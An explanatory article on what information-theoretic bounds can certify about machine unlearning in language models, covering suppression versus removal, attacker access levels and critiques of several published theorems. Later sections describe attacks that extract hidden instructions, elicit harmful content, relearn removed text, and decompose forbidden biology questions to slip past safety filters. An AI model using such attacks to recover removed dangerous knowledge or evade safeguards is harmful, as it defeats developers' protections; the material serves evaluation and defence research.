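# What information-theoretic bounds can and cannot certify about removed capabilities

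## What would a certificate of removal have to say?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the effect of chosen training data or knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy law, which in some jurisdictions gives people the right to make a company erase their personal data, and grew with copyright disputes. Safety is another motive, since a developer may want a model that can help a biology student but has little knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical bound on how much the changed model's answers still reveal about the removed material. Whether such a bound certifies that the material is gone depends on what "gone" means and on who is looking for it, and researchers use the same terms for different things.

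### Weights, outputs, prompts and fine-tuning

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building an answer token by token. The model's outputs are the answer and the token probabilities behind it. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gives high probability to the text in its training data. The model also computes hidden activations, which are intermediate numbers that exist only while it processes a particular text.

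Nobody can delete a document from a weight file the way they can delete a record from a database, where each record has its own place, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes. A one-page recipe of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits even uncompressed, less than a millionth of that capacity. So the knowledge a developer most wants to remove can be a very small part of what the weights hold.

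The two ordinary ways to get something out of a model are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means writing an input and reading the output, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning an unlearned model to bring back the removed knowledge is called a relearning attack. The result of such an attack is harder to interpret than it seems, because fine-tuning can also teach a model something it never knew.

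### Data, facts and capabilities

In its original form, unlearning aims to remove the effect of specified training data, called the forget set, while preserving the effect of the rest, called the retain set. The standard of success is a reference model, trained in the same way but without the forget set. If the unlearned model is indistinguishable from the reference model, the influence of the forget set is gone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should refer only to this case. The wider usage is probably too settled to reverse, but their complaint is fair, because many papers invoke the strict definition for its prestige and then test only whether the model fails to give certain answers.

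Removing a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, is a different task. Yoon and colleagues ask whether the model should then also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, and the training data doesn't determine the answer. There is also no obvious forget set, because the fact appears in more documents than anyone could list. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed. Conversely, a developer can remove every trace of one document's influence, and the model will still state what the document said if it learned the same thing from another.

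A capability is even harder to pin down because it is competence at a whole class of problems and generalizes beyond the examples that helped produce it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on a collection of worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and must later undo this. The developer could make the model refuse every problem in the collection, but the influence remains if the model still solves new problems better than it would have without the collection. For a skill such as planning the synthesis of a toxic molecule, there may be no such collection, since the model may have put the skill together from many harmless sources.

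For facts and capabilities, somebody has to choose the reference model. Where full retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as the last version saved before the disputed data came in, provided the developer states what the substitute does and does not approximate. Some reference is necessary because anyone can guess some things about removed data without the model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gives the example of face photographs. A person who has never seen the removed ones can still infer that most of them show two eyes. Only the additional information that the model supplies counts.

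### Suppression and removal

Suppose a library wants to withdraw a book. If a clerk deletes its catalogue entry, searches no longer find it, but the book is still on the shelf. A visitor who walks along the stacks will find it, and a clerk can put it back in circulation by retyping the entry. If the library had pulped the book instead, someone would have to bring in a new copy.

Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. After removal, the weights give no more help in recovering the knowledge than those of a model that never had it. The model's outputs can be the same in either case. Golatkar and colleagues describe a digit-reading network whose operators have cut the digit 9 from its list of possible answers, so it labels a picture of a 9 as some random other digit. That output doesn't show whether the network can still recognize a 9 internally.

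*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, ranks unlearning in three levels, from behavioral suppression through weakened internal representations to true forgetting. It places most gradient-based methods, which retrain the model to do badly on the forget set, at the lowest level and treats the highest as an open problem for large language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "shallow dememorization" for cases where a developer judges forgetting only by the model's present state and ignores what a small change to the weights might bring back. Both works tie the quality of forgetting to what an opponent can do.

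### Four levels of access

| What the attacker has | Who typically has it | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Any user of a chatbot | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Customers of some programming interfaces | Grey-box |
| Hidden activations | Outside evaluators with special permission | Grey-box |
| The weights, with freedom to fine-tune them | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one | White-box |

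The labels follow *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which puts probabilities and activations in one class. They are separate here because a bound on the probabilities is not a bound on the activations. Each level in the table includes those above it, so someone who holds the weights can compute everything else. A guarantee against someone who holds the weights therefore also covers a chatbot user, but the reverse doesn't follow.

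The borders between these levels are not sharp. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some commercial services return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens and others return none. A user can still estimate the missing probabilities by repeating the same query many times. Charnock and colleagues note that returned probabilities can also reveal details of a model's architecture. A customer who is allowed to fine-tune a model through a company's interface has an important part of the fourth level without seeing the model file.

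The term "white-box" means different things in different papers. Golatkar and colleagues use it for an attacker who can read the weights. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee against what they call white-box detectors, but those detectors use only the model's confidence in a text, the second level in the table. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would think the theorem covers far more than it does.

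### Measuring information

Suppose a removed document said whether a certain valve must be open or closed. To someone who has never read the document, the two are equally likely, so that person's uncertainty, or entropy, is 1 bit, the most that the answer to one yes-or-no question can resolve on average. The person then asks the model.

Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that one random quantity reveals about another. For a secret X and an answer Y it is

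I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the model always gives the right setting, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is right half the time, whatever the setting, the figure is 0. If it is right three times in four, the figure is about 0.19 bits, a good deal less than one might expect from 75% accuracy. A model that is always wrong also scores 1 bit, because the listener need only reverse the answer. Low accuracy on a test is therefore no proof of low information.

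A bound that holds only on average still allows some answers to reveal the secret completely. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" 99 times in 100, and otherwise gives the correct setting, averages only 0.01 bits of mutual information per answer.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

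The KL divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. In the valve example, the reference model, which was trained without the document, outputs "open" and "closed" equally often, while the unlearned model is right three times in four. The divergence of the unlearned model's answers from the reference model's is 0.19 bits. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is an average KL divergence between the distribution of answers given the secret and the distribution of answers overall. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q here gives about 0.21 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

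The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Let Y depend on X, and let someone produce Z from Y without any other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If a friend passes on the model's 75%-accurate answer but flips one message in ten, the listener hears the right setting 70% of the time, and the information falls from 0.19 bits to about 0.12. No decoding by the listener can raise it again. Similarly, the KL divergence between two distributions cannot grow when both go through the same processing.

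The theorem uses the information about X at an earlier stage of a chain to limit the information at later stages. A model's outputs come after its weights, so finding little information about X in the outputs doesn't limit how much the weights contain. The theorem also assumes that whoever does the processing brings no outside knowledge of X. A friend who has read the document can correct the message, and the theorem likewise doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes on text containing the removed fact.

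### One weight file has no distribution

All of this applies to random quantities, which could have taken other values with certain probabilities. A weight file comes from a single training run on a single dataset, and if the formula treats it as a constant, the result is 0 bits whatever the file contains. Morris and colleagues raise this problem in their own work, noting that with one model and one dataset there is no entropy to measure. Anyone who refers to "the information in the weights" must therefore say where the randomness comes from.

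Training can supply the randomness. The starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, so the same dataset yields a distribution of possible weight files, and one can compare that distribution after unlearning with the reference model's. Golatkar and colleagues do this, and they treat the forget set as a random draw when they want a statement in terms of mutual information. The resulting guarantee describes the procedure, not the particular weight file. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that this limitation is unavoidable, because training with the deleted records and training without them can end in the same weights. They compare the model to a Lego castle built from borrowed bricks, where nobody can tell which of two friends supplied a brick if both own identical ones.

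That argument is convincing for the influence of data but less conclusive for facts. If strangers can extract the valve setting from a file, the file is a problem regardless of how it was produced. Here the randomness can come from the attacker's uncertainty, since the attacker initially thinks both settings are equally likely and then learns which is right.

Morris and colleagues use compression instead of probability to define information. A file holds information about a text to the extent that having the file shortens the shortest possible description of the text. This definition works for a single file, but no program can compute the shortest description in general, so they estimate it from the probability the model assigns to the text. The estimate is reasonable for an ordinary model but can mislead for an unlearned one, because a model that merely suppresses a text assigns it a low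 probability and so appears not to hold it. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) instead adds noise to the weights and counts a weight as informative if disturbing it hurts performance. This definition also applies to a single trained network, but the result depends on the analyst's choice of baseline distribution and trade-off setting.

### What a certificate must contain

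A certificate of removal needs four entries: what is gone, which attacker it covers, what the comparison is, and with what probability it holds.

A certificate of removal must specify its target, which can be a particular forget set, a fact with its limits spelled out, or a capability with a way to measure it. It must also state the attacker's level of access and budget, because a thousand questions can reveal more than a single question, and an attacker with enough outside data can teach any model the removed material. Finally, it must compare the model with one that the forget set did not influence. Golatkar and colleagues show in a footnote that if the reference procedure may use the forget set, it can retrain on all the data, and the unchanged original model would pass.

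The probability entry covers both the size of the leak and the chance that the guarantee fails. Certified unlearning proves that the unlearned weights have almost the same distribution as the reference model's, with numerical limits on the difference. Those limits have to be small relative to the size of the secret. In one illustration, Golatkar and colleagues report that less than 1 nat about the removed data remains accessible, but a limit of 1 nat would still allow the whole valve setting to leak. The entry should also include whether each figure is an average or holds in the worst case, and over which random choices.

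The model must also remain useful, or the certificate is worthless. As Golatkar and colleagues point out, setting every weight to the same constant removes everything. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of language-model unlearning, accordingly count a removal as successful only if the leftover influence stays under a declared limit for every attack tested and the model keeps enough of its other abilities. This experimental standard covers only the attacks someone ran. A mathematical bound is attractive because it can cover every attacker of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of.

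Such a bound is an upper limit on the information about the removed material carried either by a model's answers or token probabilities (an output-level bound) or by its weights (a weight-level bound). "On average, each token drawn from the model reveals at most 0.01 bits about the forget set" is an output-level bound. It applies to an attacker who sees tokens or their probabilities, but not to one who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. Because it limits only the average, it also permits rare large leaks.

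## What do output-level bounds prove?

Forgetting-MarI, the method of Xu and colleagues with the guarantee against confidence-based detectors, is a good test case. Its training loss is a mutual information, and its theorems bound what a detector can achieve in terms of the size of that loss. In the abstract, Xu and colleagues promise a bound on the forget set's "residual influence in the trained models", but the theorems cover only the model's average predictions on the forget texts and on the retained ones.

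"MarI" stands for marginal information, the information that the forget set adds to the retain set. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained on a *Washington Post* article and a *New York Times* article about the same event, where the developer has the right to use only the *Post* article. Their method aims to remove the *Times*'s phrasing and anything that only the *Times* reported, while keeping the facts that both articles reported. This aim is sensible for copyright, but it means the method does not try to remove a dangerous fact if any retained document supports it.

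### From two sets of text to one number

Take a retained text, give the model everything before position t, and record its probabilities for the next token. Averaging these over all retained texts gives a distribution P_r for that position. The same procedure on the forget texts gives P_f. The distribution for the whole training set is the mixture

P_all = a·P_r + (1 − a)·P_f,

where a is the retain share, the fraction of the texts that the developer keeps.

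The rest of the construction is a guessing game. Someone picks a position at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads they draw a token from P_r, on tails from P_all, and a player who sees the token and its position must guess how the coin landed. The mutual information between what the player sees and the coin is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over positions:

JSD(P_all, P_r) = ½ KL(P_all‖M) + ½ KL(P_r‖M), with M = ½(P_all + P_r).

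The divergence is zero if the model's average predictions are the same for the forget texts as for the retained ones. Training lowers the divergence, with a penalty for moving the average predictions on retained text away from the original model's. Calculating the divergence requires no reference model, and the training signal stays stable because the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit. Many older methods reward the model for errors on the forget set, and because that reward has no upper limit, maximizing it can wreck the model.

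### What one token gives away

If the information is I bits, the best possible player wins the game with probability at most

1 − H₂⁻¹(1 − I),

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and H₂⁻¹ converts an entropy back into a probability between 0 and ½. With no information the player is right half the time. With 0.01 bits the limit is about 56%. By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of the token can beat that figure. The limit therefore covers every detector that plays this game, including ones nobody has invented, and this is a real advantage over testing a model against a list of known detectors.

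The game is hard to win even before any unlearning. P_r is the largest component of P_all, so with a retain share of 0.9 the two distributions overlap by at least 90%. The best player is therefore right at most 55% of the time, even if the model has memorized every forget text, and the information can't exceed 0.052 bits. A certificate of 0.01 bits only limits the player to 56%, which is weaker than the 55% limit that already holds for any model. Smaller forget sets make the game even harder to win. If the forget set is a thousandth of the data, the best player is right at most 50.05% of the time.

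A more informative game would have the player guess whether a token came from P_f or P_r, without the mixing. At a retain share of 0.9, those distributions are exactly ten times as far apart as P_all and P_r. Anyone who quotes a detection limit from the mixed game should therefore also state the retain share.

The limit also applies to a single token, and evidence adds up. Suppose each token lets the player guess correctly 55.9% of the time, and the tokens are independent draws made after the same coin toss. A majority vote over 101 tokens is then right about 88% of the time, and over 501 tokens more than 99%. (How far many queries can take an attacker who wants the content itself is a separate calculation.)

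The most important restriction is that the player sees the token and its position but not the text that came before it. A chatbot user wrote the prompt and so knows what the model is responding to.

### The perplexity theorem

Detectors of training data often use perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. If the model finds a text suspiciously unsurprising, it probably saw that text in training. Let S(u|u) be the average over positions of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of forget text u after reading the earlier tokens of u. Let S(u|r) be the same average when the model has read a retained text r instead, though the tokens it must predict are still those of u. The main theorem of Xu and colleagues limits the difference:

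|S(u|u) − S(u|r)| ≤ [2√2 / (g(1 − a))]·√I.

Here I is in nats, and g is the smallest probability the model gives to any token of u in either setting. The proof first bounds the difference between two logarithms by the difference between the probabilities, divided by g. It then undoes the mixing, which brings in the factor 1/(1 − a). Last, it uses a standard inequality to bound the distance between the distributions by the square root of their divergence.

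When I is zero, the gap is zero, and the model is no more confident about u after reading u than after reading r. When I is small but positive, the bound depends heavily on the constants. If I is 0.0001 nats, g is 0.01 and the retain share is 0.9, the theorem allows a gap of about 28 nats. But if every probability lies between 0.01 and 1, every −ln p lies between 0 and 4.6, so the gap can't exceed 4.6 nats whatever the model has memorized.

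| Retain share | Smallest probability g | Information (nats) | Gap the theorem allows (nats) | Gap the assumption on g allows (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 28.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 6.9 |

With a retain share of 0.9 and g at 0.01, the theorem adds nothing unless the information is below about 2.7 millionths of a nat. One step of the proof is loose by a factor of two, because two distributions can differ at a single token by no more than half the sum of their differences over all tokens. Tightening that step would reduce the 28 nats to 14, still three times the trivial limit. A value of 0.01 for g is also generous, since one unexpected word anywhere in the text can make it far smaller.

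Xu and colleagues advise developers to decide what gap they can tolerate, work out how much information that gap corresponds to, and train until the loss falls below that amount. These steps are in the right order, but in this example a tolerance of 0.1 nats would require a loss of about a billionth of a nat. Two random batches of text from the same book would probably differ by more than that.

### How averages can hide a memorized text

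One problem would remain even if the numbers were smaller. In an example that Xu and colleagues do not discuss, the training set has four texts, each two tokens long. The developer wants to forget "x0" and "y1" and to retain "z0" and "w1". The model has memorized all four, so it always continues x with 0, y with 1, z with 0 and w with 1.

At the first position, no text comes before the token, so the model makes the same prediction for every text. At the second position, it predicts 0 for half the forget texts and 1 for the other half, and it does the same for the retained texts. P_f equals P_r at both positions, so P_all equals P_r, the divergence is zero, and the loss on this batch, as the paper defines it, is zero. The penalty for changing predictions on retained text is also zero because nothing has changed, so training leaves the model as it is. But anyone who types x still gets 0 every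 time. A reference model trained only on "z0" and "w1" would have learned nothing that favors either answer, so each forget text still leaks its full bit.

The perplexity theorem still holds in this example because it concerns one forget text at a time. If "x0" alone is compared with the two retained texts, P_f puts all its weight on 0 while P_r is evenly split, and the information is clearly positive. The batch average hides this. But even the single-text calculation fails if "z0" is the only comparison text, since the model also outputs 0 after z. Xu and colleagues interpret such a match as a sign that the model's confidence in the forget text may be due to the retained text. That interpretation is wrong here because "z0" contains nothing about x.

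In practice, training on small random batches offers some protection. A batch that contains only "x0" and "w1" produces a positive loss, so the cancellation doesn't hold at every step. The theorem doesn't establish how much this helps with real text, which has to be measured.

By default, the experiments use a version of the loss that averages even more, pooling all positions and texts in a batch into one distribution over the vocabulary. The position-by-position version was noisy on texts of different lengths and tended to remove too much. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues state that the pooled information alone gives no general guarantee about the perplexity of a text. They do bound the difference between the pooled and position-by-position figures, but the bound divides by the smallest probability that the model gives to any token. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so that probability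 is at most 1/50,000, and the bound multiplies the variation between positions by at least 12,500.

After pooling, the bound only limits how much more often the model predicts a given word in forget contexts than in retained ones. That could be useful for a name that appears only in forget contexts. It can't certify the removal of a valve setting, because "open" and "closed" are both common words, and a model can predict the correct one after each sentence without changing how often it predicts either overall.

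### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned each model on a whole dataset, unlearned part of it, and compared the result with a reference model fine-tuned only on the rest. One dataset was *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with 10% of the sentences as the forget set. The other used *Careless People*, a memoir published after Llama's release. In one version, the forget and retain sets were two halves of the book, and in another, the forget set was a set of Reddit stories and the retain set was half the book.

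Using *Harry Potter* weakens the comparison because the novel was probably in the original training data. A reference model fine-tuned without the forget sentences may therefore have been trained on them earlier. In that case, the experiment measures whether the method undoes the fine-tuning, which is a smaller task than removing the book. *Careless People* avoids this problem for Llama.

By the paper's own measures, the method did well. The unlearned model's next-token accuracy was close to the reference model's on the forget set, the retain set and separate validation text. The method also did little harm to GPT-2's general ability. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, perplexity (lower is better) was 30.8 before unlearning, 29.9 after Forgetting-MarI and 28.7 for the reference model. Three rival methods that also protected the retain set ended between 31.3 and 35.2. Plain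 gradient ascent, which only pushes the model to do badly on the forget set, destroyed the model's general ability, raising perplexity above 10⁴³.

A second experiment used Forgetting-MarI to remove sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron from GPT-2, one character at a time. After all three steps, the model's next-token accuracy was between 13% and 15% on the removed sentences and 60% on the retained ones. Accuracy on the Hermione sentences fell from 16.2% to 13.4% during the later steps. With a gradient-ascent method that also keeps predictions on retained text near the original model's, it roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 9.6%. Forgetting-MarI's effect therefore outlasted some further training, but that training was not designed to restore what had been removed about Hermione.

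In the GPT-2 experiments on *Harry Potter*, the loss and the accuracy on forget text fell together almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the cancellation in the four-text example didn't dominate there. The guarantee still doesn't rule out cancellation, because a low loss alone doesn't show whether the model's predictions have changed or just happen to average out.

They also ran a detector that scores a text by its least likely tokens, since memorized text should contain few very unlikely ones. They report ROC-AUC, which measures how well a score separates two groups across all thresholds, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. After unlearning, the model's ROC-AUC closely matched the reference model's. This supports the claim that such a detector can no longer pick out the forget set. The match is arguably better evidence than the theorem because it is between whole models, not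 averaged predictions.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a relearning attack, so the results fit suppression as well as they fit removal.

### The theory behind the loss

The method comes from a more general framework. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, build on rate–distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe a signal if some error is acceptable. The classical problem is to minimize

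distortion + λ × (information that the description carries about the signal),

where λ sets the price of a bit. Xu and Strohmer keep this form but count only the information about something the developer wants to hide. It can be a feature such as a job applicant's gender, or the coin toss that decides whether an input comes from the retained data or from all the data. Distortion becomes the loss of performance on the useful task.

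They drop the reference model because an outsider usually can't retrain the model, and a developer who supplies the reference could fake it. Their criterion needs only the released model and the original data. They claim that if the information is low and the released and reference models both perform well on retained data, the two models' outputs must be close. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between those outputs, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event, by the sum of three terms. If each model's predictions on retained data are worse than the ideal ones by 0.05 nats and the information is 0.0001 nats, the performance term is 0.32 and the information term is only 0.014. The third term is the difference between the reference model's outputs on retained data and on all the data.

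So most of the certified closeness depends on how well the models perform, and very little depends on unlearning. The distance also compares outputs pooled over all inputs. Two classifiers can therefore disagree on two equally common questions and still have the same pooled outputs, if one gives the other's two answers in swapped order. This generalizes the four-text problem.

The term for the reference model raises another difficulty. A model that has never seen a Reddit story will still predict different words for Reddit stories than for a memoir, because the texts differ, so its information is not zero even though it has nothing to forget. Xu and Strohmer argue that a well-behaved retrained model must come close to satisfying their criterion, since otherwise its outputs would have to change faster than a certain threshold as the inputs change. But a useful model's outputs should change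 between memoirs and Reddit stories, and they can do so without an abrupt jump. A low score therefore doesn't prove that removal succeeded, and removal can succeed without one.

They do offer a certificate that an outsider can compute. If the information is at most μ nats, then the share of outputs that shift the odds on the coin toss by more than a factor of e^ε is at most

√(2μ) / tanh(ε/2).

If μ is 0.0001 nats, at most 3% of outputs can shift the odds by more than a factor of 2.7, and at most 28% can shift them by more than about a tenth. This bound is clearer than an average because it limits how common large leaks can be. Lowering the 28% to 1% would require a μ of about a ten-millionth of a nat.

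In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits was made to unlearn nearly all its training images of the digit 3. The paper acknowledges that the loss was a proxy, computed from average class probabilities rather than the full distribution of outputs. Training stopped once the proxy had fallen by 15%. If the original classifier identified almost every digit correctly, the proxy fell from about 0.036 nats to about 0.03. Even if 0.03 nats were the true information, the certificate would still allow about half of the outputs to shift the odds by more than a factor of 2.7. The unlearned network did move toward the accuracy of one retrained without those images, and more steadily than two rival methods, but the certificate contributed almost nothing to that success.

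Xu and Strohmer compare their approach to the way people suppress memories, describing the unlearning term as a blur and the performance term as reinforcement. In the psychology experiments they cite, participants who repeatedly stop themselves from recalling something later find it harder to recall. The analogy is apt, and it describes suppression, because the experiments show that a memory has become less accessible but the brain could still be storing it.

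### Entropy as a target

*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) also uses information theory to decide how much to change a model's outputs, in this case an image classifier's. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on. LoTUS lowers the network's confidence on the images it is meant to forget until it is about the same as on similar images the network has never seen. The aim is to remove, for example, what the network learned from one cat's fur pattern while keeping what it learned about cats in general.

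Uncertainty in this sense is hard to estimate, so Spartalis and colleagues use accuracy instead. The unlearned network learns from a flattened, noisy version of the probabilities produced by a copy of the original network. The flattening is stronger the further accuracy on the forget images exceeds the original network's accuracy on unseen images, and it reverses if accuracy falls too low. The justification is Fano's inequality, by which high uncertainty forces a high error rate. But a high error rate doesn't guarantee high uncertainty, since a model that always gives the wrong one of two valve settings reveals the right one. Matching accuracies is a reasonable training rule, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the information the network reveals.

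In tests by Spartalis and colleagues, LoTUS was fast and usually the best of nine methods at approximating a retrained network. It still missed its own accuracy target by a wide margin in some cases. After unlearning 10% of TinyImageNet, a ResNet18 network classified 91% of the forget images correctly, against 58% for a network retrained without them. The team interprets the extra accuracy as preserved usefulness, because the two networks' output probabilities diverged less than with any rival method. The extra accuracy could equally reflect memory of the forget images, and the output probabilities alone are not enough to tell which.

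For models too large to retrain, the LoTUS paper proposes a score that compares a network's class-by-class average outputs on forget images with the original network's averages on unseen images. Across ten smaller experiments, this score had an average correlation of 0.92 with the divergence from a retrained network. On ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images, LoTUS had the best score in the comparison, 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, where zero is ideal. The original network, which had forgotten nothing, scored 1.22 × 10⁻⁴, within about 10% of LoTUS and better than all eight rival unlearning methods.

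## How much can prompting extract when each answer leaks little?

An attacker who can only prompt a model may still prompt it thousands of times, so a limit on what each answer reveals is useful only if the number of answers is also limited.

### From one answer to a whole conversation

Call the secret T and the answers Z₁ to Z_N. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the conversation reveals into one term per answer:

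I(T; Z₁,…,Z_N) = I(T; Z₁) + I(T; Z₂ | Z₁) + … + I(T; Z_N | Z₁,…,Z_{N−1}).

Each term is the information an answer adds for someone who has read the earlier ones. If no term exceeds I bits, N answers reveal at most N × I bits.

Fano's inequality turns that total into a limit on success. In the form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) give in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, an attacker who must identify one of K equally likely secrets fails with probability at least

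1 − (total information in bits + 1) / log₂K.

Here log₂K is the attacker's initial uncertainty, so an attacker who usually succeeds must have learned most of it from the answers.

Suppose the secret is a random 100-bit key, each answer reveals at most 0.5 bits, and the attacker accepts a 10% chance of failure. The answers must supply at least 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 bits, which takes at least 178 queries, and halving the maximum leak per answer doubles that minimum.

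This doesn't make 177 queries safe. A model that prints the whole key in one answer out of 200, and otherwise reveals nothing about it, also averages 0.5 bits per answer. An attacker has an even chance of seeing the key after 139 queries and a 90% chance after about 460. To keep the chance of extraction below 1 in 1,000, a developer would have to limit the whole conversation to about 0.09 bits, or 0.0005 bits per answer over 178 answers.

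The limit on what each answer leaks must also hold given everything the attacker has already seen. In *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) describe a secret bit hidden in one of many envelopes, where every other envelope contains a note identifying the right one. With 1,000 envelopes, opening one reveals 0.001 bits about the secret on average, but using the note to choose a second reveals it completely. Testing each prompt separately would miss a similar leak in a language model that gave a secret only to users with a password, but gave the password to anyone who asked.

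Boreale and Pampaloni prove that an attacker who fixes all questions in advance can match one who adapts, by asking every question the adaptive attacker might ask and repeating them if the answers are noisy. This takes few extra questions when a database accepts only three kinds. A language model accepts more prompts than anyone could list, so a test with a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence about what an adaptive attacker could extract.

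### A formula that fails on a one-bit secret

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this reasoning to attacks on language models. Their Theorem 1 uses a simpler formula, by which an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that any one prompt reveals. The size of the secret doesn't appear, and this is already suspicious.

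If a model always gives the one-bit valve setting correctly, one answer is enough to learn it. The formula requires four queries at a tolerated error of 10%, and the number grows without limit as the tolerated error shrinks. The formula also overestimates the number of queries when answers are noisy. If each answer is independently right three times in four, it carries 0.19 bits, and a majority vote over seven answers is right 93% of the time, but the formula requires 18 answers for a 10% error.

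The last step of the proof is wrong. Fano's inequality requires the conversation to reveal at least the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that the tolerated error leaves. The proof replaces that difference with log₂(1/ε), which can be larger than the initial uncertainty.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the many-valued form behind the figure of 178. This form is correct as long as I bounds what each answer leaks, given all the earlier ones. For a one-bit secret, it gives a minimum of zero queries, which is true but uninformative. For the 100-bit key, Theorem 1 errs in the other direction, giving a minimum of only seven queries.

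| Secret and answers | Queries Theorem 1 demands | Queries the many-valued form demands | Queries that suffice for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit, always right | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 bit, right three times in four | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| 100 bits, at most 0.5 bits per answer | 7 | 178 | 178 or more |

A query limit based on Theorem 1 could therefore be badly wrong for a short secret. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, has already adopted the theorem's formula unchanged.

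### Measured attacks on seven models

The experiments in *Bits Leaked per Query* are more useful than the theorem. Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, get harmful content past safety training, or recover text that unlearning had removed. In the four disclosure settings, the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with its token probabilities, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three.

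They plotted the number of queries an attack needed against the estimated leak per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. For attacks that revised their prompts in response to the model's answers, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only reworded prepared requests, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Successful attacks took about a thousand queries with answers alone, a hundred with token probabilities and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Providers should consider this difference when deciding what to show customers.

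The many-valued form also has the leak in the denominator and predicts the same slope as Theorem 1, so the slopes don't confirm the theorem. It is also unclear what the leak estimates measure. The target in the experiments is a label for whether the attack succeeded, which carries at most 1 bit however long the hidden text is. For harmful content, a classifier computes this label from the answer, so the answer already contains all the information about the label and token probabilities can't add any. The estimates may be higher with extra signals partly because the estimator can extract information from those signals more easily.

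The estimators have a more basic limitation for certification, because they give lower bounds on the mutual information, and certifying that a leak is small requires an upper bound. Each trains a neural network to tell real pairs of answers and labels from mismatched ones, and the bound is computed from the network's success. Kaneko and Baldwin take the highest of three such bounds and call this conservative, which is sensible for showing that a leak exists. But a network that misses a pattern produces an estimate that is too low, so a small estimate can't certify a small leak.

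The paper calls the third kind of attack "relearning", but it involves no fine-tuning. A model that had unlearned the text of Wikibooks pages was prompted to reproduce each page from its title, and a close match counted as success. The results are therefore evidence only about prompting, though a reader who knows the usual meaning of "relearning attack" could easily take them as evidence about fine-tuning too.

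### Harmful answers assembled from harmless ones

An attacker can extract forbidden information without asking for it directly. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had a small language model break a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model behind safety filters, and combine the replies. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On the biology questions, the method scored 0.95 on their leakage measure with one small model and 0.59 with another. A standard method for getting past safety training scored 0.43 and 0.28 and triggered the filters more often.

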